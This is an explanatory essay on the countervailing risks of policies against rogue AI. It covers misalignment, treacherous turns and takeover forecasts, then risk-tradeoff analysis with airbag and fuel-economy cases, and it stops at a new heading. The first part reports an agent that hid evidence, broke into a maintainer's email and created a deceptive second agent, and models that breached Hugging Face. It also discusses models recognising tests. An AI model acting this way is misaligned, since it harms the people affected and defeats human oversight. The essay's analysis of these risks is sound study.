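# Countervailing Risks of Measures Against Catastrophic AI Misalignment

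## Rogue AI and the measures proposed against it

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against them. Newspapers call such a system a rogue AI. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed measures against it that range from better training methods to treaties and threats of attack. Many of these measures would also shift power between companies and states or keep information from the public, so a policy that makes rogue AI less likely can make other problems worse. Risk analysts call the danger a policy is meant to reduce its target risk, and a danger the policy creates or increases a countervailing risk.

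Suppose a government lets one company develop the most advanced AI and forbids everyone else to try. The rule would end what people in the field call a race, in which competing companies have reason to cut safety work for fear of being overtaken. But it would also leave nobody outside the company with a system good enough to test its claims, or to resist it if its managers turned the technology against the public. If the company then used its position to keep the rule in force for good, the result would be lock-in, a political or technical state that becomes practically irreversible.

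Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes the same difficulty in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) as a choice between control and distribution. He notes that some dangers are reasons to restrict access to AI, while the concentration of power is a reason to spread it widely. In November 2026, two writers who both take the dangers of AI seriously disagreed about this choice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin replies that in practice this differs little from an open bid for dominance.

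### The systems and their builders

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights automatically, adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs score well. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which engineers count in operations or in chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the right hardware can run the model and alter it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

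In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models open to the public and keep the weights private. Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which are some months behind. The leading models work as agents. Given a task and access to tools, they choose and carry out the steps themselves, sometimes doing work that would take a skilled person a day or more. To illustrate the pace of progress, Vitalik Buterin notes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024, whereas 2026 brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great open problems of mathematics for more than a century. AI also does a growing share of the research that goes into the next generation of AI, and much of the argument about danger depends on that fact.

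### From misalignment to loss of control

A misaligned AI system does what its design or instructions call for, but the design or instructions failed to capture what people wanted. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person intends the harm, and from ordinary accidents, in which the system does not work as designed.

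Training can allow that failure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rate a model's answers and the training program shifts the weights towards answers that earn high ratings. The ratings are a proxy for what the developers want, and a model can earn high ratings without doing what they want. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the method's co-inventor Paul Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warn that it rewards a high score rather than real help. Researchers use the term specification gaming for scoring well without doing the intended task. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle one spot endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

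A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe only if it could also carry out long plans and its overseers missed the fault until they could no longer switch it off. The theoretical argument for expecting this is that more resources and freedom from interruption help with almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough could seek both. It could also behave well while people could still correct it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this a treacherous turn, in which the system appears aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it has enough capability. Tests offer limited protection because models can already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano pointed out in a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

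The fault could also pass from one generation of models to the next. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Barak finds much more realistic than stories of a sudden escape, each model helps to build and align its successor, until one deceptively makes its successor even more misaligned. People who noticed late might also face human opposition. According to Gibbs, Christiano expects that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the companies or the government had caused the trouble.

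Grey and Segerie call harm catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential. Existential harm leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, which is the main reason advocates want measures in place before the evidence is complete.

There is some evidence for the risk of rogue AI. Field recounts a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When human maintainers got in its way, the agent hid evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. In July 2026, OpenAI said its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that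 hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, deny that the Hugging Face breach is a case of rogue AI. They argue that a truly general intelligence would ask whether a command still made sense, so a system that carries on without asking has reached the limits of its generality. They may be right about those limits, but an agent that cannot question a bad plan can still break into a company's servers.

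### How near the danger is

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto on AI risk, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" before the end of 2029, the claim he considered most important. Wells (2026) quotes him at length in *Driverless*. Christiano means that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. He puts the chance of a takeover at about even if development continues at full speed, but hopes the true figure is lower because governments will slow development down.

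Christiano's background gives the statement weight. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. A week after the lecture, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he estimated that the risk of takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive in that time unless development slows. Many AI researchers share his concern. In a 2024 survey cited by Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, over half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power.

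The case for short timescales depends on a feedback loop. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Christiano's warning depends on the first two claims but not much on the third, since a system could escape control long before it had rebuilt the economy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was influenced by two developments. Systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Both developments support the first claim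 but are weaker evidence for the second, because computers can check answers in mathematics but cannot check much of what a takeover would require.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of this picture. They expect AI, like electricity, to be transformative but slow to spread, because organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. They consider deception by a model an engineering problem, and say that AI also helps people to detect it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance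 of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They would put most of the effort into defences such as stronger cybersecurity, which help against both human attackers and rogue systems.

This argument is persuasive about hospitals and banks, which can watch a product for years before they rely on it. It is weaker where a model can recognise a test, because good behaviour in the test then proves less. It also has little bearing on systems used inside the company that built them, before any customer has adopted them. Patel reports Christiano's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could end up beyond human control. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) himself says that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself, a prospect he takes seriously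 but does not worry much about. METR's finding came some four months later. A doubling of pace is hardly such a break, but it is a step towards the self-improvement he described.

Barak takes a position between these two. He describes the faults of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at a task or pursue it by means nobody would approve, but it does not pretend to do the task while secretly working towards an unrelated goal. The agent with the false user fits this description because all its deceptions served the challenge its testers had set. If misalignment stays bounded, developers can use one model to monitor another, since the two share no hidden goal to conspire over. Barak admits that the bound may fail as models become more capable, and that even bounded misalignment could do great harm in high-stakes work. As AI takes over AI research, he expects misalignment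 either to grow or to shrink from one generation to the next, because it is implausible that it would stay exactly the same. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

### The measures

Alignment training works on the model itself. Developers reward behaviour that matches their intentions, close the loopholes that let a model score well by cheating, and test whether this behaviour carries over to new situations. People would have no reason to fear the capability of a system that pursued only the goals its developers intended, but Christiano told Patel that no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

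A single AI project would put all frontier development in one organisation, under one or more governments. With no competitor about to overtake it, the project could spend as long on safety as the problem required. An international project would also spare governments the fear of falling behind each other.

A developer that keeps its weights closed runs the model on its own servers and lets others use it remotely. Under restricted access, it offers its strongest models only to users it has vetted. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so keeping them closed lets the developer correct or withdraw a faulty model. It also stops careless developers from building on the model.

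Limits on compute target a physical bottleneck, the very large numbers of specialised chips that frontier training needs. Governments can count these chips, control their sale, or cap the computation used to train one model. Such limits would slow the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and would make it harder to build one in secret.

Under a licensing scheme, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Regulators base the decision on pre-release tests for dangerous abilities and signs of misaligned behaviour. The scheme could catch a fault before the model reaches the public, and the possibility of refusal gives companies a reason to do safety work early.

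A pause stops some or all frontier development for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition, so that safety research can catch up. A treaty commits several states to a pause, so that none of them falls behind by complying. Christiano makes a narrower proposal, that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, because otherwise a thief could race ahead just when a company slowed down for safety. Constantin reports that securing the algorithms could take six to twelve months. Other proposals would only slow development. Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that companies should coordinate without waiting for legislation and that development should be slower than it could be.

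States that do not trust each other enough for a treaty can threaten sabotage instead. One state warns another that it will disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, with a cyberattack or a strike on its data centres. If the warning is credible, rushing to build superintelligence is no longer worthwhile, and both sides have more time to learn how to control what they build.

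## How risk-tradeoff analysis works

A threat to disable another state's data centres might delay superintelligence, but it might also start a war. Doctors face similar choices, because a treatment for one illness can cause another. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) developed a method for judging public policy from this idea and named it risk tradeoff analysis. With colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, they tried it on nine cases, including oestrogen therapy, the licensing of elderly drivers, pesticides and climate change. Whipple had made the basic observation ten years earlier in *Redistributing Risk*, where he described how a ban on one dangerous product can push people towards a worse one, though he added that nobody knew how often this happened.

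Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, develops the comparison with medicine, where "iatrogenic" describes harm caused by treatment. His main evidence is a Harvard study of more than 30,000 patient records from over 50 hospitals in New York State. Medical care injured the patient in 3.7% of hospital stays, and about 14% of those injuries were fatal. At that rate, medical injuries would kill over 150,000 people a year across the United States, more than road and workplace accidents combined, although many of these patients were old or very ill and might have died soon anyway. About 72% of the injuries involved no error by a doctor, and most came from treatment that met the normal standard of care.

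Wiener concludes that the side effects of regulation also come mostly from competent people doing their jobs, so better design will help more than assigning blame. He thinks the previous three decades of American risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, but could have done better.

### Four types of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk brings the same kind of harm as the target risk, and whether it falls on the same people. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz use Graham and Wiener's cases of lead recycling and fuel economy to explain tradeoffs where the countervailing risk falls on different people, then criticise the method on other grounds.

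| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | Risk offset: surgery on the neck artery prevents many strokes but causes some | Risk substitution: less chlorine in drinking water means less cancer but more infection |
| **Different people** | Risk transfer: battery recycling keeps lead away from the public but exposes smelter workers and their neighbours | Risk transformation: fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but lead to smaller cars, in which more people die in crashes |

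To assess an offset, an analyst only has to subtract the strokes that surgery causes from those it prevents. For a substitution, she also has to decide how many infections are as bad as one cancer. A transfer doesn't require that comparison, but it raises a question of fairness, since it puts the smelter's neighbours at risk to make other people safer. A transformation raises both difficulties. It is also the easiest type to miss, because the new harm is often another agency's responsibility.

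A single rule can produce several types of countervailing risk at once. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, recounts Graham's chapter on fuel economy. Efficient cars are cheaper to run, so people drive more, and new cars cost more, so people keep their old ones longer. Both reactions offset part of the fuel saving. Deaths in smaller cars are an additional risk.

Another way to sort tradeoffs is by how the policy leads to harm. *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (Sunstein 1996) lists several routes: a ban may lead people to a dangerous replacement, the banned substance may itself have had health benefits, and careful screening of new drugs may keep a useful one from patients who need it. Rascoff and Revesz add lulling, in which people who feel protected take less care. They point out that the causal link is usually strong where the regulated act itself does the damage, as when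 workers stir up fibres while removing asbestos, and weaker where the harm depends on how people react. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence when the causal chain is long.

### Comparing unlike risks

*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) lists seven criteria for comparing a target risk with a countervailing risk: probability, severity, population, uncertainty, type of impact, timing and distribution.

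Probability and severity together give the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected toll as five certain deaths. Population is the number and kind of people exposed. A tiny risk to everyone who drinks tap water may outweigh a large risk to a few workers. Type of impact matters because people do not regard all deaths as equal. Wiener's 1998 article cites survey evidence that people prefer death from a sudden injury to an equally likely death from cancer by about a factor of two. Timing distinguishes harm now from harm decades away. Distribution covers who bears the risk and whether they had any choice.

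Analysts most easily bias their comparisons when the risks are uncertain, often without meaning to. Regulators commonly assume the worst about a target risk to be safe. Wiener objects that exaggerating the target risk leads to stricter rules and therefore larger side effects, which can leave people in more danger. He also reports a double standard, in which analysts accept weak evidence for the target risk but demand strong proof of the countervailing one. An opponent of regulation can reverse this double standard. The remedy in both cases is to use the same standard of evidence for both risks.

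Sunstein starts from the number of expected deaths but qualifies it, arguing that people, on reflection, also care whether a risk is involuntary, especially dreaded, unfairly shared or potentially catastrophic, and whether it falls on future generations. Neither he nor Wiener offers a formula that turns these concerns into one number. Wiener argues that this is no reason to avoid comparing risks. "Not to compare is to compare arbitrarily," he writes, because a regulator who acts, or declines to act, has already made the comparison.

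No risk is therefore acceptable or unacceptable by itself. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance. Wiener thinks this was a mistake. The larger risk may be worth bearing if every remedy is worse, and the smaller one may be worth removing if the remedy does no damage.

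### The risk protection frontier

Graham and Wiener draw the choice as a graph. The vertical axis measures protection against the target risk, and the horizontal axis measures protection against the countervailing risk. A downward-sloping curve, the risk protection frontier, shows the best combinations a society can reach with its present methods and resources. A society already on the curve can gain protection against one risk only by giving up some against the other. A risk-superior move pushes the whole curve outwards, so people become safer from both.

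Airbags are Wiener's main example. According to US government figures, driver's-side airbags saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers between the 1980s and early 1997, or about 79 people saved for each one killed. Passenger-side airbags saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, or about five people saved for each one killed. In the table's terms, the driver's airbag is an offset, and the passenger's airbag is a transfer of risk from adults to children.

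Counting lives instead of years of life also makes the passenger airbag look better, because a child who dies loses more years than an adult does. If each adult saved gained 35 years and each child killed lost 70, the airbag saved 5,740 years of life and destroyed 2,240. The deaths cancel about 39% of the benefit in years, compared with about 20% in lives. There is still a net gain, but children in the front seat were worse off. Wiener cites an estimate that a passenger airbag raised their risk of death by between 21% and 88%. He also notes that many of the adults saved had chosen not to wear a seat belt, whereas the children had no say. Of the 49 children killed by November 1997, twelve were babies whose parents had put a rear-facing seat in the front despite the warnings.

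Carmakers could fit weaker airbags, or regulators could let owners switch airbags off. Either change would mean fewer child deaths but more adult deaths, which is a move along the frontier. A "smart" airbag, which adjusts to crash speed or the person in the seat, could protect both groups. In 1998 some Mercedes cars already had an airbag that took a harder crash to open if the occupant wore a belt.

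Children could also sit in the back, as France and Germany had long required. Wiener at first called this a short-term fix, but his 2020 essay says that rear seating and smarter airbags together were the risk-superior move that overcame the tradeoff. The later view fits his definition better, because children are safer in the back seat even in a car without airbags, and adults in the front lose no protection. He gives no death counts from after these changes, so the case illustrates a risk-superior move but doesn't show how large the gain was.

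The history of surgery shows how new techniques can reduce a risk tradeoff. In the middle of the nineteenth century, between 25% and 60% of British civilians who had a limb amputated died of infection. The surgeon Joseph Lister introduced antiseptics in the 1860s and reported that deaths after amputation in one hospital fell from 45% to 15%. His antiseptics also damaged the patient's own tissue, and he spent two decades looking for gentler ones. Later surgeons sterilised their instruments with heat instead. Each advance left a smaller tradeoff between preventing infection and harming the patient. Such advances cost money, and nobody can count on finding one in time. Until one is found, people still have to accept more of one risk to reduce the other.

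### The decision rule and when to stop

Wiener writes the reduction in the target risk as ΔTR and the increase in countervailing risk as ΔCR. As a first approximation, he favors the policy with the largest ΔTR − ΔCR.

Suppose a strict rule would save 100 lives but cause 40 deaths, a moderate rule would save 80 and cause 5, and a mild rule would save 20 and cause none. The moderate rule is best because it saves a net 75 lives, compared with 60 for the strict rule and 20 for the mild one. Someone who follows the maxim "do no harm" would choose the mild rule and save 55 fewer lives than the moderate rule would. Someone who ignores side effects would choose the strict rule and save 15 fewer. Some lawyers have proposed requiring that a rule do more good than harm, but all three rules meet that requirement, so it does not help to choose between them.

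A second version of the rule also subtracts the good that the policy's money could have done elsewhere. Suppose a policy saves 100 lives and causes 20 deaths through side effects, for a net gain of 80 lives. If the same money could have saved 85 lives in another programme, the result is a net loss of five. Without the side effects, it would have been a net gain of 15. A countervailing risk can therefore turn a net gain into a net loss even when it is much smaller than the target risk.

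Whether monetary costs count as a health risk is disputed. Poorer people tend to die younger, so an expensive rule may cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein counts this effect as a health-health tradeoff, his term for any case in which reducing one health risk increases another. Rascoff and Revesz report that many analyses use an estimate of one death per $14.7 million spent, in 1999 dollars. By that estimate, a rule that costs more than $14.7 million per life saved would cause more deaths than it prevents.

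In 1992 the White House budget office used this reasoning to delay limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants. It backed down after protests in Congress, whose auditors then found that the office had applied the method incorrectly and had used it to get around a legal ban on weighing costs. Wiener would keep a policy's cost separate from its side effects. The cost doesn't determine whether the side effects are dangerous. Subtracting both the money spent and the deaths from lost income from a policy's benefits also counts the same loss twice.

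Searching for side effects takes time and staff, and people may die of the target risk in the meantime. Wiener calls this the deliberation cost, and calls the harm from overlooked side effects the error cost. A sensible regulator tries to keep the sum of the two as low as possible, which means stopping when another inquiry would add more to the deliberation cost than it is expected to take off the error cost. Suppose a study has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a problem whose correction would save 50 lives, so that it would save five lives on average. If the study would delay the rule by six months and eight people would die in that time, the regulator should issue the rule without it.

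The harm from delay depends on whether the activity may continue while the regulator analyzes it. If a dangerous activity continues until the regulator acts, a long analysis leaves people unprotected. If nobody may sell a product until the regulator approves it, as with new drugs, a long analysis keeps a useful product off the market.

Wiener admits that the stopping rule has a flaw. To know whether a side effect is worth studying, an analyst must already know roughly how large it is, and that takes some study. The analyst also can't assume that effects shrink as the causal chain grows longer, because in a complex system the fifth consequence may be larger than the first. Deciding how much to deliberate itself takes deliberation, and this regress never ends. Wiener concludes that no exact solution exists. He suggests working in stages, first estimating the likely range quickly, then looking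 more closely at whatever could change the decision, and later checking whether the first estimates were any good. In practice, a side effect deserves attention if a plausible value for it would make another policy better.

### Why regulators overlook side effects

Graham and Wiener found four main reasons why countervailing risks are neglected. The simplest is a narrow mandate. A law may require an agency to reduce one danger without giving it authority over any other, so even an official who foresees a side effect may be unable to act on it.

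Fragmentation makes this worse. In the hospitals in the Harvard study, a common cause of injury was that one specialist did not know what another had learned about the patient, such as a drug allergy. Government agencies split up responsibilities in a similar way. Limits on air pollution can lead factories to put the same waste into water or landfill, which a different office is responsible for. Wiener sees some sense in this division because specialists know more and work faster within their own field. But each new side effect may lead to a new law and a new agency, which makes coordination even harder.

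Mental shortcuts also draw attention to what is recent and visible. Esty cites the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which caused far more public anger than the burning of coal, although coal's damage to the air is well documented.

The last reason is omitted voices. People who stand to gain a lot from a rule organise and lobby for it, while those who would each bear a small part of its side effects often do not know the rule is being considered. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that agencies could safely ignore many consequences because every important interest would have a watchdog somewhere in government. Wiener replies that organising costs money, so the general public and disadvantaged minorities often have no watchdog.

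Rascoff and Revesz think he overstates this. They argue that industry and public-interest groups usually oppose each other over regulation, and that many such groups care about more than one danger. They point out that in the book's own case of drinking water, the US Environmental Protection Agency had brought both industry and community leaders into the negotiations. Their objection weakens the fourth reason but not the other three, since negotiations can still be too narrow in scope when many groups take part.

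Graham and Wiener's remedy is to "treat the whole patient", advice they borrow from medicine. Esty finds this too abstract to be useful and would rather give a small group of experts in the White House authority over several agencies.

### Ancillary benefits

Rascoff and Revesz mainly argue that the method is biased against regulation. An analyst who looks only for harmful side effects will make every policy look worse than it is, because policies can also reduce risks they weren't aimed at. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Artificial wetlands built to treat wastewater also absorb floods and shelter wildlife. Even Wiener's comparison with medicine supports their argument, because drugs can have good side effects too, as when aspirin, first used as a painkiller, turned out to help prevent heart attacks.

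Rascoff and Revesz explain the omission by the method's history. The method spread during two American movements for deregulation, under President Reagan in the 1980s and in the Republican Congress elected in 1994, when many of its users wanted reasons to reject rules. In 2001, Graham became head of the White House office that reviews regulations. Rascoff and Revesz argue that this office and the courts made the bias worse by giving more weight to neglected harms than to neglected benefits.

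*Risk vs. Risk* mentioned "coincident risk reductions" but argued that they would be less common than countervailing risks, because groups lobby to push their own risks onto others and nothing similar produces benefits for outsiders. It added that officials who noticed such a benefit would ask the recipients for political support or trim the policy until the benefit disappeared. Rascoff and Revesz answer that such lobbying could explain only transfers and transformations, and not all of those. Lobbies also have a reason to prefer policies that help outsiders, since these policies bring them allies. And some benefits cannot be trimmed away. When a power station has to emit less sulphur dioxide, it may also emit less greenhouse gas, and officials have little reason to spend effort preventing that.

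Wiener replied in 2020 that the book had always recommended counting both harms and benefits, and cited the pages. He is right about the principle, and he also called for studies of all outcomes, good and bad, in his 1998 article. But the article's decision rule contains only ΔTR and ΔCR, and its many examples are all harms. The critics can therefore fairly fault how he and others used the method, but not what it can do. Ancillary benefits can be included by adding one term, AB, so that the quantity to maximise becomes ΔTR + AB − ΔCR, less the costs.

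Counting ancillary benefits can reverse the result of an analysis. In *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues examined every major rule the Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act between 1997 and 2019. In nearly half of the cases, the outcome of the net-benefit calculation depended on benefits other than the one the rule was for, most of them from reductions in fine particles. Air pollution may be unusual, because one chimney emits many pollutants and one filter can catch several. Analysts in other fields should look for ancillary benefits just as carefully but cannot assume that they will be as large. How often the claimed harms of a measure turn out to be real is a separate empirical question.

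### Risks that allow no second attempt

Most regulators can correct their mistakes. Car safety regulators, for example, counted the deaths from airbags and changed the rules. Wiener recommends planning for corrections from the start, for instance by reviewing a rule every five or ten years, or by approving a new drug for a small group of patients before a larger one. The reviews should look for side effects as well as intended results. However, somebody must collect the data, and companies that invested under the old rule may lose money when it changes.

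Regulators face uncertainty about almost everything, but for ordinary risks they can often reduce it by trying something and observing the results. They cannot learn this way from existential harm. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that this inability to learn, more than uncertainty, is the best reason for precautions against such harm. People also tend to neglect extreme dangers, since they have never experienced one and respond more strongly to a single identified victim than to a very large number of victims.

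Learning by small steps can fail if the harm arrives late. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, model a society that moves step by step into untried territory, such as higher levels of greenhouse gas. Any step may trigger a catastrophe that appears only after a delay of unknown length, so a year without a disaster does not prove that the last step was safe. Liski and Salanié use prior beliefs and the record of past steps to estimate the danger that a catastrophe is already under way, and the best policy depends on that estimate. A society may do best to stop experimenting for a time and resume later, because a long enough wait without a disaster is evidence that the earlier steps did not trigger one.

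A measure against one extreme danger can create another, which Wiener calls a catastrophe–catastrophe tradeoff. Wiener (2005) gives several examples in *Book Reviews*, in a discussion of the judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, which favours heavy spending against unlikely disasters. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could make the collision worse, or break the asteroid into pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A war to disarm supporters of terrorism could increase terrorist recruitment and create chaos in which somebody steals biological weapons. Posner complains that people ignore unlikely disasters, and Wiener replies that it would be inconsistent to ignore those that the remedies might cause.

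He also describes a problem with counting the end of all life as an infinite loss. Even the smallest probability of it then outweighs any finite cost. The number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as one includes less likely ones, so the calculation can no longer set priorities. Both the danger and the side effects of its remedy can also carry an infinite loss.

The comparison is easier when both dangers would end humanity. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction from one cause by one percentage point and raises it from another by 0.2 points. The net gain is 0.8 points, however much one values humanity's survival. If the added danger is instead a war from which humanity would recover, the comparison depends on that value, and two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the measure.

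## What past health and environmental rules did to other risks

People who oppose a new rule often predict that it will cause some other harm. Checking such a prediction takes years of data and an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. Researchers have tried to do this for American fuel-economy standards, the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, the closure of nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident, and the replacement of toxic flame retardants. The fuel standards have been studied the longest, and economists still disagree about whether they increased or reduced deaths.

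### Fuel economy and road deaths

The US Congress created the fuel economy standards in 1975, after the 1973 oil crisis, to reduce dependence on foreign oil. They required each carmaker's cars to average 18 miles per gallon in 1978, rising to 27.5 in 1985. Carmakers could comply by improving engines or by making cars smaller and lighter, and by 1980 the average new car had lost more than 800 lb. Critics predicted more deaths, because people in the lighter vehicle slow down more violently in a collision and a small car has less room to crumple. Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, recount an early estimate by Crandall and Graham (the Graham of *Risk vs. Risk*) that implied 2,000 to 3,000 extra deaths a year.

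The best-known figure comes from a 2002 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. *Effectiveness and Impact of Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Standards* estimated that lighter vehicles led to about 2,000 extra deaths in 1993, with a range of 1,300 to 2,600 after allowing for statistical error. The estimate used a government analysis of how deaths change when vehicles get lighter. Taking 100 lb off every car would have meant about 300 more deaths in 1993. Taking 100 lb off every light truck, a class that includes vans and SUVs, would have meant about 30 fewer, because trucks would have done less damage to the cars they hit. Cars in 1993 weighed about 700 lb less than in 1976, and light trucks about 300 lb less, which works out to about 2,100 extra deaths from lighter cars and roughly 100 fewer from lighter trucks.

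This is an estimate of the effect of lighter vehicles, and the standards were only one reason vehicles got lighter. Expensive fuel also pushed buyers towards small cars, so the Transportation Research Board, a division of the council, called the standards' share of the deaths uncertain. Two members of the committee, David Greene and Maryann Keller, thought the true effect might be zero. Another of the council's committees had already declined in 1996 to endorse a draft of the government analysis. Its members worried that drivers of small cars may differ in age or aggressiveness from drivers of large ones, and that the analysts had not fully separated the effects of the driver from those of the car.

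Road deaths per mile fell throughout these years, and the majority had a good answer to the popular objection that this showed lighter cars had done no harm. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, made that argument in 1991. Seat belts, better roads and less drunk driving were reducing deaths at the same time, so the right comparison is with a heavier fleet on the same roads, which might have been safer still.

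Later economists looked at the spread of car weights as well as the average. A heavy car protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits, so drivers who buy heavier cars for safety are in a kind of arms race. Bento and colleagues traced the weights of models sold from 1954 to 2005, a period that includes two decades before the standards, and examined 17 million police-reported accidents in 13 states. They estimated that light models lost the most weight under the standards, 40 to 50 lb for each mile per gallon. The wider spread of weights made collisions deadlier, but the fall in average weight more than offset this. When they simulated the same accidents without the standards, they found that the standards had saved 171 to 439 lives a year.

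They assumed, however, that the rule made no difference to crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or more than three vehicles, which excluded 56% of the deaths. Lighter cars do less damage to a pedestrian, so the omission probably leaves out more lives saved than lives lost.

Jacobsen (2012), in *Fuel Economy and Safety*, reached the opposite result. He modelled how the standards change which classes of vehicle people buy, allowing for differences in the drivers each class attracts, and found 149 additional deaths a year for each extra mile per gallon. Jacobsen's 2013 version puts the harm at 33 cents per gallon of petrol saved. Bento and colleagues object that models like his hold each vehicle's weight fixed, although redesigning vehicles is a much cheaper way to comply over three to five years. This objection is strong for the original standards, because carmakers did redesign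 their cars under them. The range of 1,300 to 2,600 deaths is therefore a poor measure of the rule's own effect, and the evidence does not even establish whether the rule raised or lowered the death toll.

Any deaths would be a risk transformation and would have to be weighed against a large benefit. The committee calculated that better fuel economy since 1975 was saving 55 billion gallons of fuel a year, or 43 billion after subtracting the fuel used by the extra driving that cheaper travel encourages. US carbon emissions were about 7% lower as a result, though fuel prices were partly responsible.

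Regulators corrected the design without waiting for economists to agree. Jacobsen had found that either of two changes to the rule would bring the extra deaths close to zero while saving the same amount of fuel. Under the newer standards, each vehicle's target depends on its footprint, the area between its wheels. Shrinking a car doesn't help a manufacturer meet the standards, but using lighter materials does, which in theory makes the roads safer. The council had suggested tying targets to weight, among other options. That could have made the roads more dangerous. Japan's weight-based standards rewarded heavier cars and, according to a study that Bento and colleagues cite, increased the danger to other road users.

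The safety argument has since shifted from vehicle weight to price. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) weakened the standards in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026). Regulators now expect an average of 34.9 miles per gallon by 2031 instead of 50.4, CBS News reports in *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). In *Freedom Means Affordable Cars*, the U.S. Department of Transportation claimed that its proposal for the rule would save more than 1,567 lives. NHTSA's head reasoned in a Department of Transportation release that weaker standards make new cars cheaper, so more families can replace old cars with safer ones. Forty years of argument over weight do little to confirm or refute that claim.

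### Refrigerants that warm the climate

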